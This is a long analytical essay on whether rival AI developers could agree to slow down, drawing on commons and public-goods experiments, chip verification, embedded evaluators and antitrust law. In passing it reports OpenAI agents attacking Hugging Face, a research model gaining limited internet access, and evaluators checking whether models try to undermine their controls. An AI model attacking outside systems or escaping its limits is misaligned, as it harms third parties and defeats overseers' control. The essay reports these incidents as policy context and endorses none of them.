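Part of the problem was that students who were fined despite having contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round. Strong fines limited this effect, but students kept using them throughout the game, and under noise, earnings with strong fines were about the same as without any fines.

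The noise was also fairly mild. In the groups with regular fines, a record of "no contribution" was correct more than 90 percent of the time on average, because about half of the students had kept their tokens. Even with noise this mild, punishment cost the groups more than it gained them.

Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni found in 2010 that people punish readily even when their information is poor, and that when the information is noisy enough, groups do worse with the option to punish than without it. Ambrus and Greiner point out that these games were short, and that punishment often brings no net benefit in short games even when the information is accurate.

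Requiring players to agree before anyone is punished does not necessarily help either. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (Van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) found that such a rule did not raise cooperation under noisy public monitoring.

### When a flag is wrong half the time

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 percent of developers are breaking an agreement at any given time, and that a check flags 80 percent of the developers that are cheating but also 10 percent of those that are complying. In 1,000 checks, it would on average flag 80 cheating developers and 90 complying ones.

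| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Complying (900) | 90 | 810 |

Of every 170 developers flagged, 80 are guilty, or about 47 percent. Innocent developers outnumber guilty ones nine to one, so the check flags more innocent developers than guilty ones even though its error rate is low. Four compliant developers, each checked every quarter, can together expect between one and two false flags a year.

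Punishment can still deter cheating under these conditions, because each check flags 80% of developers that cheat and only 10% of those that comply. If the penalty is $F$, cheating raises the expected penalty from $0.1F$ to $0.8F$. To cancel a $20 billion gain from cheating, $F$ must be about $29 billion. But a developer that complies would then expect to lose about $2.9 billion at every check for something it hadn't done, which is a strong reason not to join the agreement.

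The problem gets worse when the threat of a penalty works. If only 1 percent of developers cheat, only about 7 percent of flagged developers are guilty. Rivals would then be reluctant to impose a penalty that is almost always undeserved, and if developers expect this reluctance, the threat no longer deters them.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Requiring both checks to flag a developer catches 64 of the 100 cheats and only 9 of the 900 innocent developers, so about 88 percent of developers flagged twice are guilty. The penalty needed to cancel the $20 billion gain from cheating rises slightly, to about $32 billion, but the expected cost to a complying developer falls from $2.9 billion per check to about $0.3 billion.

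Errors in repeated checks often aren't independent. If a check flags a developer because of an unusual but permitted training run, repeating the check will probably flag it again. The second check should use different evidence, such as interviews with staff after a suspicious power reading. A first flag therefore justifies inspecting a developer but is weak grounds for punishment.

### Counting chips and finding ideas

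The accuracy of real checks would depend largely on what an agreement limits. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months, and the chips need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore start with the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of evidence about large-scale computing. One is security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, which record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so together they could supply the independent checks that the flagging example calls for. The methods that depend on people could begin with relatively little preparation, but nobody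 knows how well they would work. The technical methods still need substantial research before states could rely on them.

Physical access can make up for some of the verification technology that is not ready yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that most verification methods need years of development, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

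*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. One of them, published by Ben Harack and colleagues in 2025, includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, a registry of chip locations, inspections of chip factories, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers. The paper sorts all these measures into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, directing new chips to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

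Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because a violation will need fewer chips as AI becomes more efficient. Small facilities look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more places to search. New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies can make them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, locates 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the measures are technically feasible, not whether governments or companies would accept them.

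Research ideas leave fewer traces than training runs do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide to find around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models. No known method can reliably detect computing on that scale. An agreement that limited only training runs would therefore leave developers free to compete through better algorithms, and Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithmic research too.

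Ideas become more visible as researchers develop them. Many that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer usually needs much more computing power to find out which are worth using. The people who can advance the frontier are also few, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 measures that might help verify compliance, though some aren't ready or may prove undesirable. Several rely on people inside the companies. An agreement could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for those who report financial wrongdoing, or it could station auditors at each company. Nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could also review a company's code and report only apparent violations, so that inspectors needn't see the company's trade secrets.

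Automation could make research harder to monitor, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. It could also make monitoring easier, because watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. Efforts to pace AI development would have to cover this automated research, which outsiders can barely observe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

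In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

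Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, which reveals little about how a company trained it or is already using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator and has since taken on embedded work, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

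Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also pays Accenture for the work, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to flag that company's defection, which would lower the detection rate in the earlier example.

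In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment and workspace at the company, and Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

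METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented the first results on 5 November. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a rival would want to know before agreeing to slow down. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

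Rivals therefore see a public verdict without most of the evidence behind it, and have to decide how far to trust METR. They have some reason to trust it, because it has published conclusions that a company might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

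Access doesn't remove all the noise, either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An agreement to limit how much AI speeds up research would be hard to verify even if every company shared all its files, because the companies can't yet measure this speedup well themselves.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

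The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The team can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo Research can say so, so readers get at least a hint that something is missing.

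Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

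In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

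OpenAI's pilots mostly examine whether its models behave safely and whether its monitoring would catch unsafe behavior. They make safety effort more visible, but a rival still couldn't learn from them whether OpenAI had secretly broken a promise to slow down. Evaluators could check for this. METR is well placed to do so because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could judge them by the same standard, but it would need access that neither company could restrict in response to unfavorable findings. In November, Amodei proposed that federal legislation require embedded evaluators, which could give them such access if lawmakers included it in the requirement.

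## Whether talk between rivals restrains them

In laboratory experiments, letting people talk is one of the most reliable ways to make them hold back. In theory, what economists call cheap talk should change nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player can promise to cooperate and then defect. A company's promise to slow down is cheap talk if it binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs.

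### Talk in the token game

Ostrom and colleagues added talk to the eight-player token game in two ways. Some groups met once and then played in silence, and others could talk before every round. Groups usually discussed which total would earn them the most and how to divide it. Each player then chose in private, and nobody enforced any agreement.

The table shows the results that *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports as a share of the maximum yield. The last column converts each share into the number of tokens that would produce it if the group put in the same total every round.

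| Tokens per player | Talk | Share of maximum yield | Equivalent steady total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 21% | 68 |
| 25 | Once | 55% | 60 |
| 25 | Before every round | 73% | 55 |
| 10 | None | 34% | 65 |
| 10 | Before every round | 99% | 40 |

With 10 tokens each, groups that kept talking came very close to the best total of 36. With 25 tokens each, they did much worse. Their total, if steady, was 55, only about a third of the way down from the selfish total of 64 to 36. If it swung from round to round, average use was somewhat lower than the column shows. The yield looks better than that because the first tokens withdrawn from an overcrowded pool bring the largest gains. If the danger from AI depends on how fast developers move, a deal could capture most of the joint profit from holding back and still leave much of the danger.

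Players with 25 tokens had more reason to cheat than players with 10. If the other seven players each keep to 4.5 tokens, a cheat gains at most 36 cents with 10 tokens and 62 cents with 25. Ostrom compares the two games to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chainsaws. In the 25-token game, the defection rate was 25 percent after a single conversation and 13 percent when players could talk before every round. Frontier developers are like the farmers with chainsaws because they can train a much larger model whenever they like.

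Practice may explain a little of the improvement. Groups in the sessions with repeated talk had more experience by the time they talked, because they first played ten silent rounds (Schmitt, Swope and Walker, *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*). But silent groups tend to drift towards the selfish level, about 40 percent of the maximum, so practice alone can't explain results of 73 or 99 percent.

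### Speech, text and fines

Talk also raised cooperation in other experiments. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemmas and similar games found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person in a talking group is more cooperative than about 84 percent of people in silent groups.

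Face-to-face discussion increased cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so it may be somewhat weaker among the three or four leading AI developers. It did not differ significantly between people who talked only before a repeated game and those who also talked during it.

Balliet compared separate experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain some of the gap between speech and writing. Text can work well when people can write freely. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and two others put 165 students into groups of five, and each group collected tokens worth 2 cents each from a computer screen. New tokens grew next to old ones, so a group that grabbed everything at once collected few more than the 210 it started with, while a patient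 group could collect about 665 in four minutes.

Each group played six of these four-minute periods. In three of them the players had no way to talk or punish. In the other three they could exchange text messages beforehand, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both. Without chat or punishment, groups cleared the screen of tokens in about 90 seconds. Groups often agreed to wait for the tokens to multiply when they could chat. In a statistical model of all the periods, chat added about 92 tokens to a base of 298, while punishment added about 4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

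Groups that had chatted in the first three periods also continued to do well after losing the chat. Groups that lost both chat and punishment did worse afterwards, but only if they had used the punishments. Players slowed down after a punishment only if they could talk. Without an explanation, a player who loses two tokens can't tell whether the offence was taking too much, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports another commons experiment, which also found that informal agreements helped and that peer punishment added nothing.

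### Why talk works

Janssen admits in *Science paper*, a blog post about the 2010 experiment, that the researchers aren't sure why talk had such a strong and lasting effect. Several reasons are plausible, and AI developers could reproduce some more easily than others.

One explanation for the effect of talk is that it helps a group work out the best joint plan. Such help seems to matter little in simple games. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir told commons players exactly which joint strategy would earn the most, and their behaviour changed for only one round. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found no effect when they did the same in a public goods game. Planning probably matters more when the problem is complicated, as it was for students who had to decide when and where to collect tokens. AI developers face an even harder problem, since nobody knows the best pace of development. They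 don't need to meet in person to work on it, and published essays or technical standards might be enough.

Promises are more demanding because players need to see whether the others keep their word, and they need later rounds in which to respond. In the token game, groups that talked before every round, unlike those that talked only once, could compare the previous round's total with what everyone had promised and scold whoever had cheated, even without knowing who it was.

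Schmitt and colleagues made promises harder to check by letting only six of the eight players talk. In some sessions the other two were people in another room, and in others a random draw decided what those two put in. The six broke their agreements more often when they could blame the other two for a high total. They also foresaw this problem and had trouble reaching any agreement.

Outsiders can wipe out most of the gain from a deal even if nobody inside it cheats. Suppose that in the 25-token game six players keep to 4.5 tokens each and the other two invest whatever earns them the most. The outsiders then put in 15 tokens each, and each of the six earns a surplus of 17 cents a round, compared with 16 cents if there were no agreement and 41 if all eight had joined. If the outsiders had only 10 tokens each, they could do less damage, and each of the six would earn 28 cents. So an agreement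 among the leading American developers might gain them very little if the developers outside it can expand quickly.

Talk may also help people judge each other's intentions. Many people are willing to hold back if they expect others to, and a conversation can give them that expectation. Meeting in person probably helps, because people can notice things in a voice or a face that they would miss in a prepared statement. Balliet's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Knowing that a rival intends to hold back is enough to make restraint the better choice in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

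Finally, talk might increase cooperation by giving strangers a common identity. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that social norms explain the effect better. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* supports this view, because talk about the task increased cooperation in its experiment while talk about other things did not. If a common identity were the main cause, both kinds of talk should have helped.

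Group identity can even work against restraint. *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons* describes a commons in which players were divided into groups and shared output within their group. When players could talk only within their own group, they shirked less and the groups competed harder with each other. Employees of an AI company talk to their colleagues much more than to people at rival companies.

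Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, reason that cooperation should survive after talk ends if talk works only through better understanding or a group identity, but should fall if people have to keep renewing their promises and norms. Cooperation survived in the 2010 experiment, but in the token game a single conversation helped less than repeated ones. One possible reason for the difference is that players in 2010 could watch each other collect tokens, so they had less need of fresh promises. The next table gives a rough judgement based on all this evidence.

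| What talk does | Needs face-to-face contact? | Needs visible compliance? | Needs repeated talk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a joint plan | No | No | Only when circumstances change |
| Produces promises | No, but it helps | Yes | Yes, especially if cheating is tempting |
| Reveals intentions | Probably helps | Not at first | Helps |
| Creates a group identity | Probably helps | No | Unclear |

### Talk between competing sellers

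Talk also helps competing sellers, who resemble AI companies more than commons players do. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, talk raised profits for any number of sellers, but medium-sized industries gained the most. Two sellers often keep prices up without talking, so they have less to gain from it. *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* makes this point with markets of two, four and six sellers.

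Fonseca and Normann also found that sellers kept colluding after they could no longer talk. This gives some hope that a few meetings could produce lasting restraint, although collusion between sellers harms their customers.

*Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared sellers who could share verifiable facts about past conduct (hard information) with sellers who could make unverifiable statements about future conduct (soft information). Prices rose only slightly with hard information and substantially with soft information. Facts about the past let sellers see whether somebody has cheated, but the sellers first need to agree on what counts as cheating. Reports from embedded evaluators would be mostly hard information, so this evidence suggests they would work better alongside an explicit promise than without one.

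Announcements do less than conversation to help rivals cooperate. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, sellers could either announce non-binding prices or write to each other freely. Announcements helped them settle on a high price only when there were just two sellers and they were alike, while free written discussion helped in a wider range of cases. There are more than two leading AI companies, they differ greatly, and their public exchanges look much more like announcements than discussion.

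### What happened in autumn 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. New York time on 12 September. About an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30. According to Berkowitz, Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. So one rival's statement seems to have prompted others to agree, at least in public.

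The four men had endorsed a fairly loose form of pacing. Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. He added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time.

Eight days later OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI's November report *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model having gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August, nearly a month before Amodei's essay.

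Anthropic's delay came to light on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. He said no security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.

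Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These claims can both be true because a company can lose six weeks on one model while its research, and everyone else's, continues.

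The waiting period could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates come from a highly uncertain model. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for some of the six-week delay, because stolen weights would cost it money whether or not they endangered anyone else.

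### Did the talk cause the delays?

The more immediate cause of OpenAI's pause was that its model had just got onto the internet, although the order of events suggests that talk led to restraint. A company in that position has reasons to stop training whatever its rivals have said. The August pause also shows that OpenAI was prepared to stop before the four leaders endorsed pacing.

Anthropic's delay had no such incident behind it, so talk is a more plausible cause there. But the worries that led Amodei to write the essay, about faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, could also have led him to delay the model even if no rival had answered. Anthropic also announced the delay as a step it had taken on its own.

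Politics could also explain some of what the companies did. The September statements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were pressing for action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Anthropic's announcement came less than two weeks after its shares began trading and accompanied proposals for federal legislation. A company could hold back to influence lawmakers even if it expected no restraint from its rivals.

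Laboratory experimenters can compare groups that talk with groups that don't, but nobody can observe what the AI industry would have done if Amodei had kept quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of at least one notable delay that autumn was 60 percent without the statements, and 80 percent with them if talk works. Someone who thought it equally likely that talk works or doesn't should then raise the probability that it works only from 50 to 57 percent after seeing a delay, because a delay was likely anyway.

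The delays don't look much like a laboratory agreement in timing or size either. Groups in the token game typically agreed on a number of tokens for each player and then watched the total. OpenAI and Anthropic had no common target. OpenAI stopped for eleven days because of its own incident, and Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model.

The talk may still have had some effect. Altman's public agreement may have made it harder for OpenAI to resume quickly, and Amodei may have found six weeks easier to defend to colleagues because his rivals had endorsed the idea. Better evidence of an effect would be internal documents in which a company made its delay depend on what others did, or a case in which a company sped up again after a rival broke its word.

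### Agreements that may be illegal

A more basic difference between the laboratory and the industry is legal. An experimenter can simply let players talk, but competing companies that agree to hold back may be breaking the law.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally decide by itself to delay a product, even if it knows that a rival has done the same. The two companies could break the law if they agree to delay. Courts treat agreements to cut output especially harshly, because customers usually end up with less choice and higher prices.

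On 18 September, six days after the four leaders' statements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if the companies control safety through private, self-serving agreements.

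Much will depend on whether the statements amounted to an agreement. Similar public statements are not usually enough by themselves, and these four men hadn't agreed on how much to slow down. That vagueness helps their companies in court, but it makes the statements less useful as promises. An agreement would have been easier to keep if it had set a speed and a date, as players in the token game would have done.

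The legal risk adds an expected cost to talking. In the earlier invented example, each of four developers loses $1 billion by delaying, and each delay saves every developer, including the one that delays, $300 million. If all four delay, each comes out $200 million ahead. Suppose the delay costs subscribers $1 billion. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so the companies would owe $3 billion if they lost the case, or $750 million each if they split it equally. At a 10 percent chance of losing, each company's expected gain from the joint delay falls from $200 million to $125 million. Above about 27 percent, each company should expect to lose money by joining the delay.

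People still talk when they have to give something up to do it. In one version of the token game, players could talk only if they voluntarily raised a set sum, and groups still averaged around 80 percent of the maximum yield, according to Ostrom. In the 2014 experiment, students who had to stop collecting tokens to type also did better than silent groups, though they improved significantly less than groups that could chat freely beforehand.

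But antitrust law affects what rivals can discuss as well as how risky discussion is. A company can publish its safety methods with little risk, but asking a rival how long it will wait if everybody else waits three months is much riskier. The experiments suggest that this second kind of conversation, about the task itself and future conduct, produces most of the increase in cooperation.

### Whether to make an exception

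Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. The companies later approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

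The administration's phrase means that the companies want to keep newcomers out. President Trump had already rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", although a later White House accord encouraged some of the safety steps Amodei wanted. The suspicion about newcomers may be right, because a slowdown that the leading companies design together could include safety requirements that only large companies can afford.

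*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. This is only a rough guide to expert opinion, because the Chamber represents businesses and doesn't say who or how many were on each side.

One opponent pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. Another argued that if developers can't be trusted to keep frontier models safe, they should be regulated in advance. A third suggested that an ordinary standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. There was also a practical objection to involving Congress, which was that legislators might write rules that technology soon makes obsolete, while an agency can change or withdraw its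 guidance fairly easily.

Companies may avoid even harmless cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. One opponent of an exemption conceded this but considered it acceptable. At least one respondent would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, because competition might otherwise erode gradually.

The Justice Department can give companies guidance in a business review letter, stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. But such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented the September class action.

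A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes the companies' position harder still. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. One of the Chamber's experts cites the case as a reason for agencies to issue guidance that doesn't require weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. But if the case rules out the safety defence, agencies can't restore it, and only Congress could give the companies firm protection for an explicit slowdown.

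The seller experiments support keeping any exemption narrow. People who have learned to trust each other about one thing may use that trust for another, and the sellers in Fonseca and Normann's experiment kept prices up after their conversations ended. Companies given a one-year exemption could likewise compete less hard on price after it expired. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the talks to specified safety measures, requiring a government official to attend, and barring discussion of prices and customers.

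The government could also set the speed limit itself. The companies would then not need an agreement with each other or an exemption, and the plaintiffs in the class action say they do not object to this approach. But a company that slows down because the law requires it is not showing restraint, and the experiments on talk would provide little evidence about whether it would obey.

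## Sanctions that the players choose for themselves

Rivals who want more than a promise could agree on penalties among themselves without waiting for a government. In the 25-token version of the commons game, groups that agreed on their own penalties came closer to the maximum than any others.

### Fines in the token game

Ostrom and colleagues tested fines with and without talk. After each round, players learned how much each of the others had put into the pool, though not who they were, and could pay a small fee to fine one of them a larger sum. In some sessions the experimenters introduced this option. In others, players who already knew the game talked once and then decided whether to have fines, and four of the six groups adopted them.

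The fees and fines are a loss to the group, so the table shows the yield as a percentage of the maximum, before and after subtracting them. Each player had 25 tokens.

| Talk | Fines | Yield before costs | Yield after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21 | 21 |
| None | Imposed | 37 | 9 |
| Once | None | 55 | 55 |
| Once | Imposed | 85 | 67 |
| Once | Group could have them but declined | 56 | 56 |
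| Once | Group adopted them | 93 | 90 |

When players could not talk to each other, fines made groups poorer. Fines raised the yield by 16 percentage points but used up 28 points, or about 91 cents of the eight players' possible surplus of 324 cents a round. In groups that had chosen their fines, fining cost about 10 cents a round. Those groups rarely needed to fine anyone because players broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent in groups that declined fines.

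When players could not talk, most of the fines hit heavy users, but a few looked like blind revenge. The players had also never agreed on how much use was too much. Talking let players agree on a limit, and a fine then meant that somebody had exceeded it.

The comparison can't show that choosing caused the difference between 67 and 90 percent. The groups that chose had more experience, and a group that votes for fines may consist of people who were going to cooperate anyway. Four groups is also a very small sample.

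### The choice and the rule

Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman found a way to separate these explanations in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine was just large enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. A computer then randomly either followed the vote or ignored it and picked a rule itself. Some groups therefore had the fine because they had chosen it and others had it by chance, and the researchers knew how every student had voted.

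Roughly 70 percent of students cooperated right after their group had chosen the fine, compared with about half when the computer had imposed the same fine. Part of the gap arose because groups that chose the fine contained more people who had voted for it, and those people cooperated more anyway, but most of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Among students who had voted for the fine, about four in five cooperated if the group had chosen it and fewer than three in five if the computer had. Students who had voted against it behaved much the same either way.

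Choosing a rule seems to make it work better, at least for the people who wanted it. One likely reason is that a successful vote shows each player that most of the others want to cooperate, which is what a player in a stag hunt needs to know. If that is the main reason, a developer could learn the same thing from rivals who publicly back a rule, provided it believes them.

*Learning from regulatory failure*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, reviews other commons experiments in which groups complied better with fines and limits they had voted for or worked out together. Groups with conflicting votes tended to comply poorly. In the paper's own experiment, 288 students managed a simulated resource for real money. At first, some groups could neither talk nor impose penalties, some could do both, and some could only impose penalties, which the researchers call regulatory abuse. Half of the groups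 later received guidance on using penalties sparingly, for example by discussing whether and why to use them.

Groups that began without penalties, or with both talk and penalties, soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements. Because those agreements worked fairly well, the groups never found out how penalties could improve on them. Groups that had suffered from using penalties without being able to talk learned to use them well if they received guidance, but many of those without guidance gave up on penalties or designed cruder ones. This suggests that a voluntary agreement among AI developers that works fairly well could delay the penalties they would need when the temptation to cheat grows.

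### Who joins

In all of these experiments, the rules covered everyone in the group, but companies can usually refuse to join. Two experiments on joining differed in what outsiders received, which explains why their results seem contradictory.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose between two communities at the start of each of 30 rounds. Both played a public goods game, but only one allowed members to reward and punish each other. About a third of the players chose the community with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90 percent were in it and contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other community had fallen to almost nothing.

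Players could see what people in both communities earned, and the difference was large. Each had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and a community's pot grew by 60 percent before its members split it. Members each ended up with 32 tokens if everybody contributed all their tokens, and 20 if nobody contributed. Players in the community without sanctions got nothing from the other community's pot, so staying there became steadily less attractive.

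An AI company that keeps racing still benefits from the added safety when others slow down. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied this kind of situation in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Four players first decided whether to join an organization that would punish any member who didn't contribute fully. The organization then came into force only if everyone who had joined agreed to it. Outsiders could keep their money and still share the benefits.

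Here are the earnings if each player has 20 tokens and each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. These figures exclude the small cost of running the organization.

| Members | Each member's earnings | Each outsider's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | none |

Three members do better than they would with no organization, so purely selfish players should accept one outsider. Everyone would like to be that outsider, who earns 44, more than anybody gets when all four join. In the experiment, however, players mostly refused to set up an organization that left somebody out. The organizations they did set up usually included everybody.

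This stubbornness can be useful. If the other three will go ahead regardless, a player gets 44 by staying out and 32 by joining. If they will go ahead only if all four join, the player gets 20 by staying out and 32 by joining. A developer that says it will slow down only if every capable rival does may therefore be bargaining sensibly. If one rival would rather have no agreement, the tactic fails and the others give up a worthwhile partial deal for nothing.

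Developers could also make their situation more like the one in the 2006 experiment by giving members benefits that outsiders can't have. Members might share reports of dangerous incidents only with each other, or governments might buy AI only from companies that accept outside audits. These benefits would have to be worth more than the customers an outsider could win by racing.

### When punishment backfires

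Players sometimes punish people who don't deserve it. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. When players could punish each other, the average contribution was about 18 of 20 tokens in Boston and less than 6 in Athens. People punished cooperators more in places where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weaker.

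The students probably acted partly out of revenge, since a player who has just paid a fine can guess that a high contributor imposed it. Something similar could happen in an industry body that judges its own members, because the company that shows the most restraint makes the others look bad, and they could use the body's procedures to find fault with it.

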